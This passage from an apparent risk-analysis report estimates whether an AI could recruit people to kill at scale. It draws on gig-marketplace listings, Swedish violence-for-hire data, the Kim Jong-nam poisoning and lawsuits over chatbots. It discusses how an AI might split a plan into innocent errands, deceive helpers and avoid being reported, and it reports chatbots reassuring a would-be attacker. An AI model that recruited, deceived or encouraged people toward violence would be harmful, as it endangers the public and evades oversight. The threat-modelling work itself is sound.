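Some evidence suggests that workers avoid jobs that demand too much of them, though this evidence concerns privacy. YeckehZaare cites earlier research in which workers avoided tasks that required them to be tracked. In his own data, listings that asked for more intrusive proof, such as identification or repeated checks, had slightly fewer applications, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for how long each listing had been online.

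Counts of listings and applications cannot measure refusal, because they leave out workers who read a task, disliked it and didn't apply, as well as requests that an AI model declined to post. An experiment could measure both kinds of refusal by giving models and workers tasks that ranged from innocent to plainly harmful and recording the point at which each refused. This would give a much better estimate of the willingness rate, p, than the marketplace data can.

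The $15 listing was still public after 841 views, so either nobody had reported it or no report had led the site to remove it. People would probably react much more strongly to a request for violence than to one for an email account, and the site was only weeks old. But a marketplace where nobody reads the reports would lower s, the share of reports that lead someone to stop a plan.

### Cheap to find, but willing to do what?

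A typical listing in the February data had 695 views and cost the customer almost nothing. Suppose that each view came from a different person and that the model's invented rates applied, so that one person in a hundred would agree to a violent task and one in five hundred would report it. A single listing would then reach about seven willing people, with a 25% chance that nobody reported it. The marketplace would save the AI from contacting 695 people itself, but just as many people could report the listing.

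So the difficulty of finding people no longer offers much protection, at least for small tasks that people can do openly. But the recruitment argument relies mainly on people refusing once they understand that a task is meant to kill, and no public listing in either study is known to have asked anyone to hurt another person. Hundreds of thousands of profiles and a median price of $25 suggest that an AI could easily find someone to collect a package. We can't estimate p for murder from these figures, and the people who applied for these jobs might refuse to kill as readily as anyone else.

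## People hired online for shootings and sabotage in Europe

Scandinavian gangs have for years offered teenagers money online to kill people, and some have accepted. Whoever orders a shooting is often in another country and may never meet the shooter. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes threats, assaults and killings for a fee, which organisers often direct from a distance. These crimes are the closest human equivalent of an AI hiring people for violence. European governments accuse Russia's intelligence services of recruiting people for arson and sabotage in much the same way.

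### Sweden's young recruits

Police call the business "violence as a service". It grew out of feuds between Swedish gangs, many over the drug trade, and then spread to other countries. In April 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, launched a Swedish-led task force against it called GRIMM. A year later GRIMM covered 11 countries and had led to 280 arrests, as Blackburn (2026) reports in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*. It had also identified more than 1,400 people with links to such violence.

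The best-known network is Foxtrot. ta3's *Lacní a nahraditeľní* (2026) attributes about 35 killings to it since 2022, along with several attacks and attempted attacks on Israeli targets in Europe.

Many recruits are very young. La Tercera's *Cómo Suecia logró disminuir los tiroteos en medio de crisis de violencia* reports that gangs offered money to children aged 12 to 14 for murders and bombings. Until recently, Swedish courts could not punish anyone under 15, which made such children valuable to the gangs. Parliament decided in the summer of 2026 to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 14, according to UA.News' *Gangs in Sweden increasingly recruit girls to transport weapons*.

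According to police figures reported by the local newspaper Skaraborgs Nyheter, the share of shooting suspects who were under 18 doubled between 2019 and 2024, and about ten children under 15 were involved in fatal shootings in 2024. Swedish prosecutors can ask a court to decide whether a child too young to be punished committed a crime. They did so for 38 children under 15 in 2024 and 68 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Ground News' *More and more children under 15 are being brought to justice* (2025). Sweden's justice minister, quoted by GDN Online, said that 52 children under 15 stood trial in 2025 on suspicion of murder or attempted murder.

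Not all serious crime by children is hired violence. *Children under 15 who commit serious offences* (Karlsson and Westlund, 2025) found that suspected offences involving children under 15 had doubled in a decade, mostly because of a rise in suspected assaults. The murder cases are a much better guide to how many children will try to kill for money, although some of those suspects may have had other motives.

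### How many people accept

There is no direct way to calculate the willingness rate, p, because nobody has counted the refusals. A teenager who ignores an offer to shoot someone does not appear in any police statistics.

GRIMM's figures do not give an acceptance rate. According to Večernji list's *EU istrage vode do liste najtraženijih*, investigators identified 14,000 online accounts and 1,417 people in the first year, or about one person for every ten accounts. People had used those accounts to arrange crimes, so the 14,000 leave out teenagers who received an offer and did nothing. One person may also have several accounts.

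The 1,417 people also include many who did the hiring. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* covers the first 193 arrests, which Europol divided into 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 "enablers" who supported the business and six instigators who ordered the violence. Two thirds of those arrested were suspected of something other than carrying out an attack.

The Swedish trials can be used to estimate roughly how many children are willing to take such jobs. Sweden has about 370,000 children aged 12 to 14. If all 52 suspects were in that age group, about one in 7,000 went on trial for murder or attempted murder in a single year. Some may have been innocent or played only a minor part. But the figure omits children who accepted a job and whom the police never noticed, as well as those who would have accepted but never received an offer.

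The last omission probably matters most, because the gangs can't have approached every child in the country. Nobody has measured how many they approached, but if it was one in ten, which is a guess, the 52 suspects would be about one in 700 of the children they asked. That suggests p for a targeted killing could be well above one in ten thousand, at least among teenagers whom gangs choose to approach.

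These teenagers may be unusually easy to recruit. Children are more impulsive than adults, and those under 15 did not face prison. Some also had little choice. Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) says recruiters groom or coerce young people into carrying out attacks. A gang can threaten a boy's family, and he will believe the threat because he knows what the gang has done to others. An AI without a violent reputation or people on the ground would find it harder to coerce people this way.

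The gangs also work in a country where many people already have some connection to organised crime. UA.News reports that Swedish police have recorded about 62,000 people in or around criminal networks, roughly 0.6% of the population. A gang may also offer a teenager the chance to join a group they admire, which an anonymous AI might not be able to match. But gangs also recruit outside their own neighbourhoods. *Polisens larm inför sommarlovet* (Lund, June 2026) reported that Stockholm police were finding many young people from other municipalities who were about to be recruited for killings.

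Money motivates recruits, though it is hard to say how strongly. Dnevni avaz's *Mreža smrti hara Evropom* (2026) puts the price of a killing at €25,000 in its headline but does not make clear how typical that is. ta3 reports that Foxtrot seldom has to pay, because the police often catch the recruits first. If so, some teenagers will attempt murder for a promise of money from someone they have never met, and an AI might be able to hire killers even if it could not prove that it would pay.

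We can't infer from these cases how many people would help to kill thousands of strangers. A gang's recruit may see the victim as a criminal who chose a dangerous life, and the shooting as part of an ongoing feud. Someone willing to carry out that shooting might still refuse to attack a crowded train.

### How many people each recruit kills

Data on deaths are much better than data on refusals. The figures in the table come from La Tercera for 2022 and 2026, Skaraborgs Nyheter for 2023 and 2024, and Polisen, the Swedish police authority, for 2025.

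| Year | Shootings in Sweden | People shot dead | Deaths per shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 391 | 62 | 0.16 |
| 2023 | 368 | 54 | 0.15 |
| 2024 | 270 | 44 | 0.16 |
| 2025 | 158 | 44 | 0.28 |
| 2026, to 6 August | 48 | 12 | 0.25 |

From 2022 to 2024, shootings killed 160 people, about one for every six shootings. The higher rate in 2025 was partly due to a mass shooting at an adult education centre in Örebro that February, which killed ten people and was unrelated to gangs, as ERR's *Rootsis langes tapmiste arv mullu viimase 13 aasta madalaimale tasemele* notes. Without it, there were 34 deaths in 157 shootings in 2025, or about one death for every five shootings.

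Deaths per helper, k, must be lower than deaths per shooting, because a shooting can also involve a driver or someone who hides the gun. Bombings lower the figure further. Swedish police recorded 189 bombings in 2025, up from 136 in 2024, according to a police statement quoted in Fria Tider's *Första månaden utan dödsskjutning*. Many were aimed at homes and businesses. If each of the year's shootings and bombings, apart from Örebro, involved one recruit, the 34 gun deaths come to about 0.1 per recruit, or 0.05 if each attack involved two.

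This calculation is crude because it leaves out anyone killed by a bomb and treats every attacker as hired, although some gang members presumably shot people without being hired to. But even if the true value of k were 0.2, an AI that relied on this kind of violence would need five million recruits to kill a million people. At 0.05 it would need 20 million. At the two deaths per helper assumed in the model, it would need only 500,000.

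The business has spread to Sweden's neighbours, but it has not caused large numbers of deaths there either. Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, recorded 19 people killed in the country in 2025, the first year in its records with fewer than 20. Only three cases involved firearms. Five killings took place in public, and in four of those the killer was the victim's relative or current or former partner. These figures suggest that few of the killings were contract killings by strangers. In Denmark, Politiken's *Alle vi børn i Gangsterby* reports, police arrested up to 20 Swedish teenagers in a single year as they attempted contract killings, mostly in Copenhagen.

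The death rate is low partly because the recruits are bad at killing. Alexander Wallenius, who coordinates operations for the Swedish police, said many of the gunmen are very young and have never committed a violent crime before, so they are more likely to hit a bystander or the wrong target. Shootings between gangs killed 23 bystanders and injured 30 in three years, according to La Tercera.

The main reason, though, is that most of these jobs have a single intended victim, or none. Nobody hired the Örebro gunman, and he killed ten people in one attack, nearly a quarter of everyone shot dead in Sweden that year. GRIMM's cases include a shooting in the Dutch town of Oosterhout that killed three people, for which police arrested three suspects. The low value of k in the Swedish figures therefore reflects what the organisers ordered as well as what a recruit with a gun could do. An AI that wanted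 as many deaths as possible would order attacks on more people. But even if every recruit killed ten people, as the Örebro gunman did, a million deaths would take 100,000 recruits.

### How often plans come to light

In 2025, Swedish police registered 240 cases of people preparing bombings they did not carry out, more than the 189 bombings that took place. In the 12 months to March 2026, they recorded 230 such cases and another 48 that appear to be failed attempts. Johan Olsson, head of the police's national operations department, takes the figures as a sign that officers are intervening earlier. Police also seized more hand grenades than were detonated.

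Taken at face value, the 2025 figures show that 56% of the known plans ended at the preparation stage and 44% ended in an explosion. A 44% chance might be enough for an AI that needed only one recruit. If it needed ten, and each succeeded or failed independently, all ten would succeed about once in 3,600 attempts. In practice, the arrest of one recruit would often lead the police to others.

The real success rate could be higher, because one planned bombing may produce several reports of preparation, or lower, because some plans are never counted if the recruit gives up before anyone notices. The figures for failed attempts also don't separate cases where the recruit backed out from those where the device didn't work or the police arrived in time, so they can't show how often people who accept a violent job later withdraw.

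Swedish police said that towards the end of 2025, more parents were contacting the authorities out of fear that a child was about to commit a violent crime, and that this had helped to stop several attacks. UA.News reports that in Järfälla, outside Stockholm, parents patrol the streets at weekends and report anything suspicious. In the model, only people who receive a request can report it, but the recruiters had presumably never approached these parents. A recruit's family and friends may notice that something is wrong. They have more chances to do so when a plan takes longer, and fewer when the recruit is an adult who lives alone.

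Spanish police also foiled about ten planned murders on the Costa del Sol in a year, according to *Police prevented around ten gangland killings on the Costa del Sol* (Díaz Alcalá, 2026). We don't know how many plans they missed, so we can't calculate the share they stopped.

Catching recruits has not been enough to stop the organisers. In the model, the first effective report ends the plan, but a real gang can replace an arrested gunman, and a teenager who has never met his employer can tell the police little about him. Foxtrot has operated for years despite frequent arrests. To weaken the networks, police have had to find the people who run them. Only six of GRIMM's 280 arrests in its first year were of senior figures, and police arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters in August and September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service'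 networks in Spain, France, Morocco*, one of the five, a 21-year-old Swede, is suspected of involvement in about 20 serious violent offences.

Recruiters were the largest group among GRIMM's first 193 arrests. An AI could do their job, and police couldn't arrest it. To stop it, investigators would have to trace the computers it ran on or the accounts it used, and a company or government would have to shut them down. If nobody could do that, arresting recruits would stop individual attacks, but the AI could recruit more people.

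### Sabotage for foreign states

Foreign states reportedly use such recruits too. In *Polismyndighetens årsredovisning 2024*, Sweden's national police commissioner wrote that foreign powers were increasingly using organised crime. She did not name any, but when the US Treasury sanctioned the Foxtrot network in March 2025, it accused the network of attacking the Israeli embassy in Stockholm on behalf of Iran.

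European officials most often accuse Russia. Many think its intelligence services turned to hired amateurs after European governments expelled hundreds of suspected Russian spies in 2022. Russia denies organising sabotage.

The best-documented British case concerns a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that was storing aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, had used the messaging app Telegram to communicate with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain has banned as a terrorist group. In March 2024 he arranged for other men to set fire to the building. The fire caused about £1 million of damage but injured nobody. Earl and a second man pleaded guilty, and a jury at the Old Bailey convicted three others of aggravated arson. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

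The trial also shows that people who know about such a plan may keep quiet. The jury convicted a sixth man of failing to tell the police what he knew about planned attacks. At least six people therefore knew something about the group's activities, and there is no sign that any of them reported it. The group had also discussed attacking a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnapping their owner, a Russian dissident. Police arrested Earl about three weeks after the warehouse fire, before that could happen. Ordinary detective work after the first attack prevented a second, but it could not have prevented mass death if the first attack had caused it.

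Other recruits have been caught too. A Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian to more than three years in prison for an arson attack on an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024, when he was 17. Prosecutors said his handlers had promised him €10,000 and a used BMW. But two men whom Poland accused of damaging a railway line for Russia in November 2025 escaped to Belarus, according to Prime Minister Donald Tusk. We can't tell from trials how often recruits get away, because a fire never leads to a trial if nobody discovers its cause.

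Counts of incidents in the Russian campaign vary with what researchers include. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024. By December 2025, the Associated Press had listed 145 incidents since the invasion of Ukraine, but its list also covers cyberattacks and propaganda, which need no local recruits. Neither count gives the number of people who received an offer, so they are no better than the Swedish figures for estimating p.

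Arson and sabotage attributed to Russia have killed very few people, if any, so k for this campaign is close to zero. One plot could have raised it considerably. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight centres in Leipzig and Birmingham and near Warsaw. Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, told parliament that the plane would have crashed if the Leipzig parcel had ignited during the flight. That single parcel could have killed the crew and perhaps many people on the ground. Whether the people who handled such parcels knew what was inside is a question for the evidence on unwitting helpers.

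### Why the campaigns stayed small

A shortage of recruits is not a good explanation for the small number of deaths in Sweden. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) takes its title from a description by Europol's former head, and Swedish police said recruitment of young attackers continued on a large scale in 2025, even as shootings fell to less than half their 2022 level. If willing teenagers had been running out, the police would probably have seen recruitment fall too.

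Capable recruits may have been scarce, though. In the same statement, police attribute the rise in bombings in 2025 partly to the gangs' reduced ability to carry out fatal shootings, since young recruits often find it easier to attack a building than to use a gun. Hand grenades were also easy to get. An AI could also struggle to find capable recruits, because someone willing to commit murder may not be able to do it. It could give a recruit advice, but it couldn't easily give him experience or steady nerves.

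The sponsors' limited aims explain much more of why the death tolls were small. Gangs wanted to kill or frighten particular rivals, and a massacre would have brought more police attention without winning them more of the drug market. Russia also had good reason to avoid mass casualties in NATO countries, which might have drawn it into a wider war. These cases include no organiser who tried to recruit enough people to kill thousands and failed. The small death tolls are therefore weak evidence that an AI with much larger aims would fail.

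Police work almost certainly helped reduce the violence. Shootings in Sweden fell from 391 in 2022 to 158 in 2025. There were 39 in the first half of 2026, down from 86 in the first half of 2025. Swedish police recorded 24 people shot dead in the 12 months to June 2026. Reuters' *Homicides in Sweden hit lowest level in over a decade in 2025* (2026) reports that killings of all kinds also fell, from a peak of 124 in 2020 to 84 in 2025. Police and politicians credit new methods, more resources and wider powers, including much broader use of wiretapping.

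They have an obvious interest in that explanation, and shootings might instead have fallen because gangs had fewer reasons to fight. But police said in early 2025 that gang conflict and demand for violence remained high, even though shootings had fallen by more than a quarter in a year. That makes the alternative less likely, although it is the police's own assessment. The timing is also consistent with an effect from arrests abroad, where several gang leaders had been directing attacks.

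A few hundred attacks a year in a country of fewer than 11 million people led to new police powers and a task force of 11 countries. An AI that tried to kill a million people with guns and grenades would face a much larger response. At 0.2 deaths per recruit, it would need five million recruits. If one in 700 of the people it approached agreed, it could find one recruit by asking about 700 people, but to find five million it would have to ask about 3.5 billion, nearly half the world's population, while governments responded to the attacks that had already taken place.

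## People who helped without knowing it

The freight workers who handled the parcels that caught fire in Leipzig and Birmingham in 2024 presumably didn't know what was inside. The recruitment argument depends on the assumption that an AI's helpers would have to know what they were doing, like the teenagers whom Swedish gangs hired to shoot people.

An AI could probably recruit many more unwitting helpers than willing ones. Suppose, again with invented values, that one person in ten accepts an innocent-looking errand and one in 10,000 reports it as suspicious. The AI would gain about a thousand helpers before the first report, instead of five. But if each helper caused two deaths, the AI would be exposed after about 2,000 deaths. Deception makes mass death much more likely only if each helper can also cause many deaths.

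### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korea's leader Kim Jong-un, died on 13 February 2017 after an attack at Kuala Lumpur airport. His attackers used VX, a banned nerve agent, which prosecutors said two women had smeared on his face. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said they had thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. Prosecutors charged them with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia.

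Siti gave her account to the South China Morning Post after her release. She was working as a masseuse in Kuala Lumpur, earning 20 ringgit per customer, when a taxi driver introduced her to a man who called himself James and claimed to make prank videos for YouTube. He paid her 400 ringgit, about $95, for 15 minutes of smearing lotion on strangers in a shopping mall. She played similar pranks over the next few weeks. When she questioned the work, James told her that such shows were very popular in Japan, and she believed him.

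Two weeks before the killing, Siti visited her parents and told them about her new job and the chance of a trip to America. Her mother asked her not to move too far away. The night before the attack, she celebrated with friends, one of whom said on video that Siti was going to be a celebrity. Unlike the Swedish parents who alerted the police, Siti's family and friends had heard nothing worrying.

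### What the court established

Airport cameras recorded Doan putting her hands on Kim's face from behind. The evidence against Siti was weaker. Radio Free Asia's *Footage Does Not Show Indonesian Attacking Kim Jong Nam* reports that the chief investigator admitted under cross-examination that the recording did not show her touching him. BenarNews' *Indonesian Defendant in Kim Jong Nam Murder Case Freed, Returns Home* reports that her lawyer told reporters the prosecution had only traces of a breakdown product of VX on her clothes. Siti says Doan reached Kim first and that she herself froze and then ran.

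In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, ruled that there was a prima facie case, meaning the evidence was strong enough that the women had to answer it. *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* (Ng, 2018) reports that he inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and four North Korean men. He thought the women had hurried to separate washrooms to get the poison off their hands. *Jong-nam murder accused must enter defence* (Lim, 2018) reports that he also said the attack did not look like a prank, because nobody told the victim it was a joke or showed him the hidden cameras.

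The women's conduct has innocent explanations too. Siti says one of the men told her the target was an arrogant boss who might get angry, so she should leave quickly. Her lawyer says the women washed their hands because the liquid was oily, and that nobody had told them to wear gloves. Someone who knew the liquid was a nerve agent would have had a very good reason not to hold it in her bare hands, unless the men had lied about the danger. *Kim Jong-nam's Murder*, a commentary for the Asia Society, is too confident in claiming that the women clearly knew what was going on. It relies largely on how fast they left, but people who had just annoyed a stranger might also leave fast.

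The court never heard the women's defence. On 11 March 2019, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti without giving a reason. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Siti Aisyah freed on Indonesia’s request, says AG* (2019), Indonesia's law minister had told Malaysia's attorney general in a letter that she had been deceived, and the attorney general's reply mentioned the good relations between the two countries. The judge refused to acquit her because the prima facie case still stood. The Star's *Siti Aisyah "surprised" by court decision to drop Kim Jong-nam murder charge* (2019) notes that the court could recall her if fresh evidence emerged.

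Prosecutors at first refused to drop the charge against Doan. In April they offered her a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means, and she pleaded guilty. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, and she went home in May. BenarNews' *Malaysia* (2019) reports that the new charge stated she had intentionally injured Kim with VX, but that her lawyers still maintained she had not known what the substance was. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Malaysia put diplomacy first in both women's cases.

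No court therefore decided whether either woman knew that she was taking part in a killing. Siti's account is detailed and plausible, but she had a strong motive to give it, and nobody tested it at trial. Doan's knowledge is harder to judge, because she touched Kim and later admitted injuring him intentionally.

### The men who left the country

The four North Koreans had arrived in Malaysia on different days from 31 January. KSL's *Policeman testifies that 4 N. Koreans fled after Kim killing* gives the names the investigating officer read out in court: Ri Jae Nam, whom he called the mastermind, Hong Song Hak, Ri Ji Hyon and O Jong Gil. Hong and Ri Ji Hyon reportedly put the liquid on the women's hands. Ng reports that all four men left the country that morning. An official from the North Korean embassy met them at the airport before they flew out, as did an employee of Air Koryo, the state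 airline, who had arranged their tickets.

Three more suspects avoided police questioning by sheltering in the embassy, according to DW's *The Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. The South China Morning Post identifies Siti's recruiter, James, as an agent named Ri Ji-u. Police found a photograph of him on her phone but no record that he had entered Malaysia. They also used the name James for O Jong Gil.

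Interpol issued an alert for the four men in March 2017, but police believed they were already back in Pyongyang. North Korea denies involvement, and Malaysia never officially accused it. The judge said he could not rule out a political assassination but had found no firm evidence of one.

Even if both women were deceived, at least four other people apparently knew the plan. Six people took part in one death, or about 0.17 deaths per helper, much the same as for hired shootings in Sweden, so the women's apparent ignorance did not make the killing efficient. It mainly meant that they could not give the plan away, and that the police were left with two suspects who could tell them little about the planners.

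An AI could have done some of the men's work. James spoke neither English nor Indonesian and communicated with Siti through Google Translate, so a chatbot could have recruited her and answered her doubts at least as well as he did. But someone had to bring a nerve agent to the airport, put it on the women's hands and point out the victim. An AI would have needed other people for those jobs, and whoever handled the nerve agent would have been much harder to deceive than Siti.

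If the women were telling the truth, the case shows that the last person in a chain can be unwitting, but not that everyone in it can be. The team also seems to have had the support of a state, which an AI acting alone would not have.

### Innocent agency

Lawyers dealt with unwitting helpers long before AI agents existed. In English law, an innocent agent is someone who commits the physical act of a crime without knowing what they are involved in. Courts convict the person who used them as if that person had committed the act. Krook illustrates the rule with an old case, *Saunders and Archer*, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. The example is odd because Saunders wanted to poison his wife and had not planned for her to pass the apple on, but it does show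 that someone can kill without being guilty of anything.

Helpers do not have to know every detail to be guilty. Under English law, a person who assists a crime must know at least the "essential matters" that make it one. Krook adds that someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing. Lawyers call this wilful ignorance. Siti told the South China Morning Post that she "was thinking only about the money", but failing to wonder about a job is different from suspecting a murder and choosing not to ask. Many real helpers would probably be neither fully aware nor completely innocent.

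Krook worries that an AI agent could divide a criminal plan into errands that are lawful on their own and hire a different person for each. None of them would see enough of the plan to recognise it. The doctrine of innocent agency would then place the blame on the planner. But an AI is not a legal person, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind, so no court could convict it.

If a human had told the AI to commit the crime, the court could convict that person instead. Krook considered four actors in each of five scenarios, mostly under English law, to find out how often somebody would be liable.

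| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with a lawful goal commits a crime to achieve it | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user bypasses the AI's safeguards to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the AI together | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
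| Several AI agents recruit one another and hire people | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of these 20 combinations, Krook counts one in which the actor is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on a factor such as knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the actor is not liable. These totals are correct if "unlikely" is counted as conditional liability and "very unlikely" as no liability.

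Five of the nine are the AI itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. The combinations also don't measure how often crimes would go unpunished, since some scenarios may be far more common than others. But the first row is the closest to an AI that has escaped human control, and if the workers in it know nothing, nobody is liable. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls this kind of problem a "liability gap".

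Prosecutors may then pursue whoever they can reach. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 incident involving a self-driving Uber test car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead. Krook expects similar pressure to blame hired workers when nobody can identify the user. Something similar happened in Kuala Lumpur, where the two women were the only suspects in custody. The doctrine would have worked against the four men if Malaysia had been able to arrest them.

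All this matters to the recruitment argument mainly because the threat of prison may discourage people who know they are being asked to kill, but it can't discourage people who think they are doing an ordinary errand. Krook suggests that courts might come to expect workers to take reasonable care when an AI hires them, and he proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, where the risks are common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to ask more questions. It could also backfire, because someone who discovers he has helped with a crime is less likely to tell the police if his ignorance is no defence.

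### Who might notice

Defenders of the recruitment argument can reply that people other than the helpers might become suspicious. A supplier may wonder why a customer wants something dangerous, and laboratory staff may recognise what they are being asked to make. This reply is good when the request is dangerous in itself, because a false explanation doesn't change what the product can do. It is much weaker for ordinary errands. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that lawful jobs of the kind Krook describes set off no alerts, and the filters that Mehta and Deshkumar tried on RentAHuman would probably miss them too.

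The protection that suppliers and laboratories provide depends on how often they would catch a disguised request. The Kim case doesn't show this, because a state may have its own source of nerve agent and never need to approach a supplier. An AI without a state behind it would probably have to get past people who can recognize dangerous materials, so those people matter more to the argument than couriers or gig workers.

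Another reply is that people revise their view of a job once they hear that it has hurt someone, but this helps only if they connect the harm to what they did. Police came for Siti two nights after the killing, when the four men had already been gone for two days. She says she assumed the police were checking on foreign workers. When they told her that she had been involved in a murder, she laughed and said they were joking.

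News of the first deaths would be a much greater obstacle to a plan that needed many separate killings than to one that needed a single act. After the reports from Kuala Lumpur, anyone offered money to smear something on a stranger's face would have had good reason to refuse and call the police. An AI that wanted to kill a million people one or two at a time would need new cover stories as the public learned about the old ones. But if a single act could start an epidemic, the deception might have to work only once, and news of the deaths would come too late to prevent the release.

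Finally, some acts, such as shooting a stranger for money, are hard to disguise. The prank story disguised even the attack itself, but making it work against one victim took weeks of preparation and men on the spot. Skilled work is probably harder to disguise than a simple errand, because a chemist or biologist who understands a task well enough to do it may also understand what the product could do. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders kept much of their weapons work secret from ordinary members, but they still needed trained people who knew what they were making.

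## Chatbots, persuasion and people who turned to violence

If helpers have to know what they are doing, an AI needs people who are willing to do it. In the model, the willingness rate, p, is fixed, so an AI can only look for people who would agree anyway. An AI that could talk people into violence would raise p. Several people have attacked others, or prepared to, after long exchanges with chatbots, but it is hard to tell whether they would have done the same without the chatbots.

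### A crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer came across Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail wore a metal mask, carried a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For about three weeks he had been exchanging messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on Replika, an app for chatting with AI characters. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and explained his findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

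Some of the messages look like encouragement. Three days after joining Replika, Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

But Chail had made his plan long before he used the app. Hilliard found that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021 and had applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. His main motive was revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians.

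The judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before the illness, which began in September at the earliest, and that he was still significantly responsible. The judge sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

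The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One psychiatrist thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give him because he was lonely and suicidal. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. The judge recorded these views but did not find that the chatbot had caused the attempt.

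The chatbot also helped to end the attempt. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and the judge accepted that this was why he gave up. An AI trying to get the Queen killed would presumably not have told him that, so the case is a poor guide to what deliberate persuasion could do.

Chatbots may also lower the reporting rate, q, if people confide in them instead of in friends. Chail wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. His family thought he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and he sent his sister and about thirty others a video of his threat four minutes before he surrendered. If he had told a friend what he told the chatbot, the friend would have had almost three weeks to call the police.

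### Lawsuits over help and silence

Lawsuits in the United States accuse chatbot companies of contributing to killings, attempted killings and suicides. In September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm, as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). There were far fewer attacks than suits, because thirty of the suits were new claims about one school shooting and others concern suicides.

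The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Police say Phoenix Ikner killed Chabba and another man. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), the family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

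OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is not legally a product and so cannot be a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

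In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that they allege ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies. They also accuse the company of negligence for not warning the police. OpenAI had banned her first account for violent content in June 2025, but she opened a second.

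OpenAI says the messages on the first account did not show an imminent and credible risk, its threshold for telling the police, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered on 3 December that most of the chat logs become public. She did not rule on whether OpenAI was negligent.

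James Gates, a man from North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Even if true, his claim would not establish whether the chatbot had persuaded her to want to poison him.

### Delusions and a mission near Miami airport

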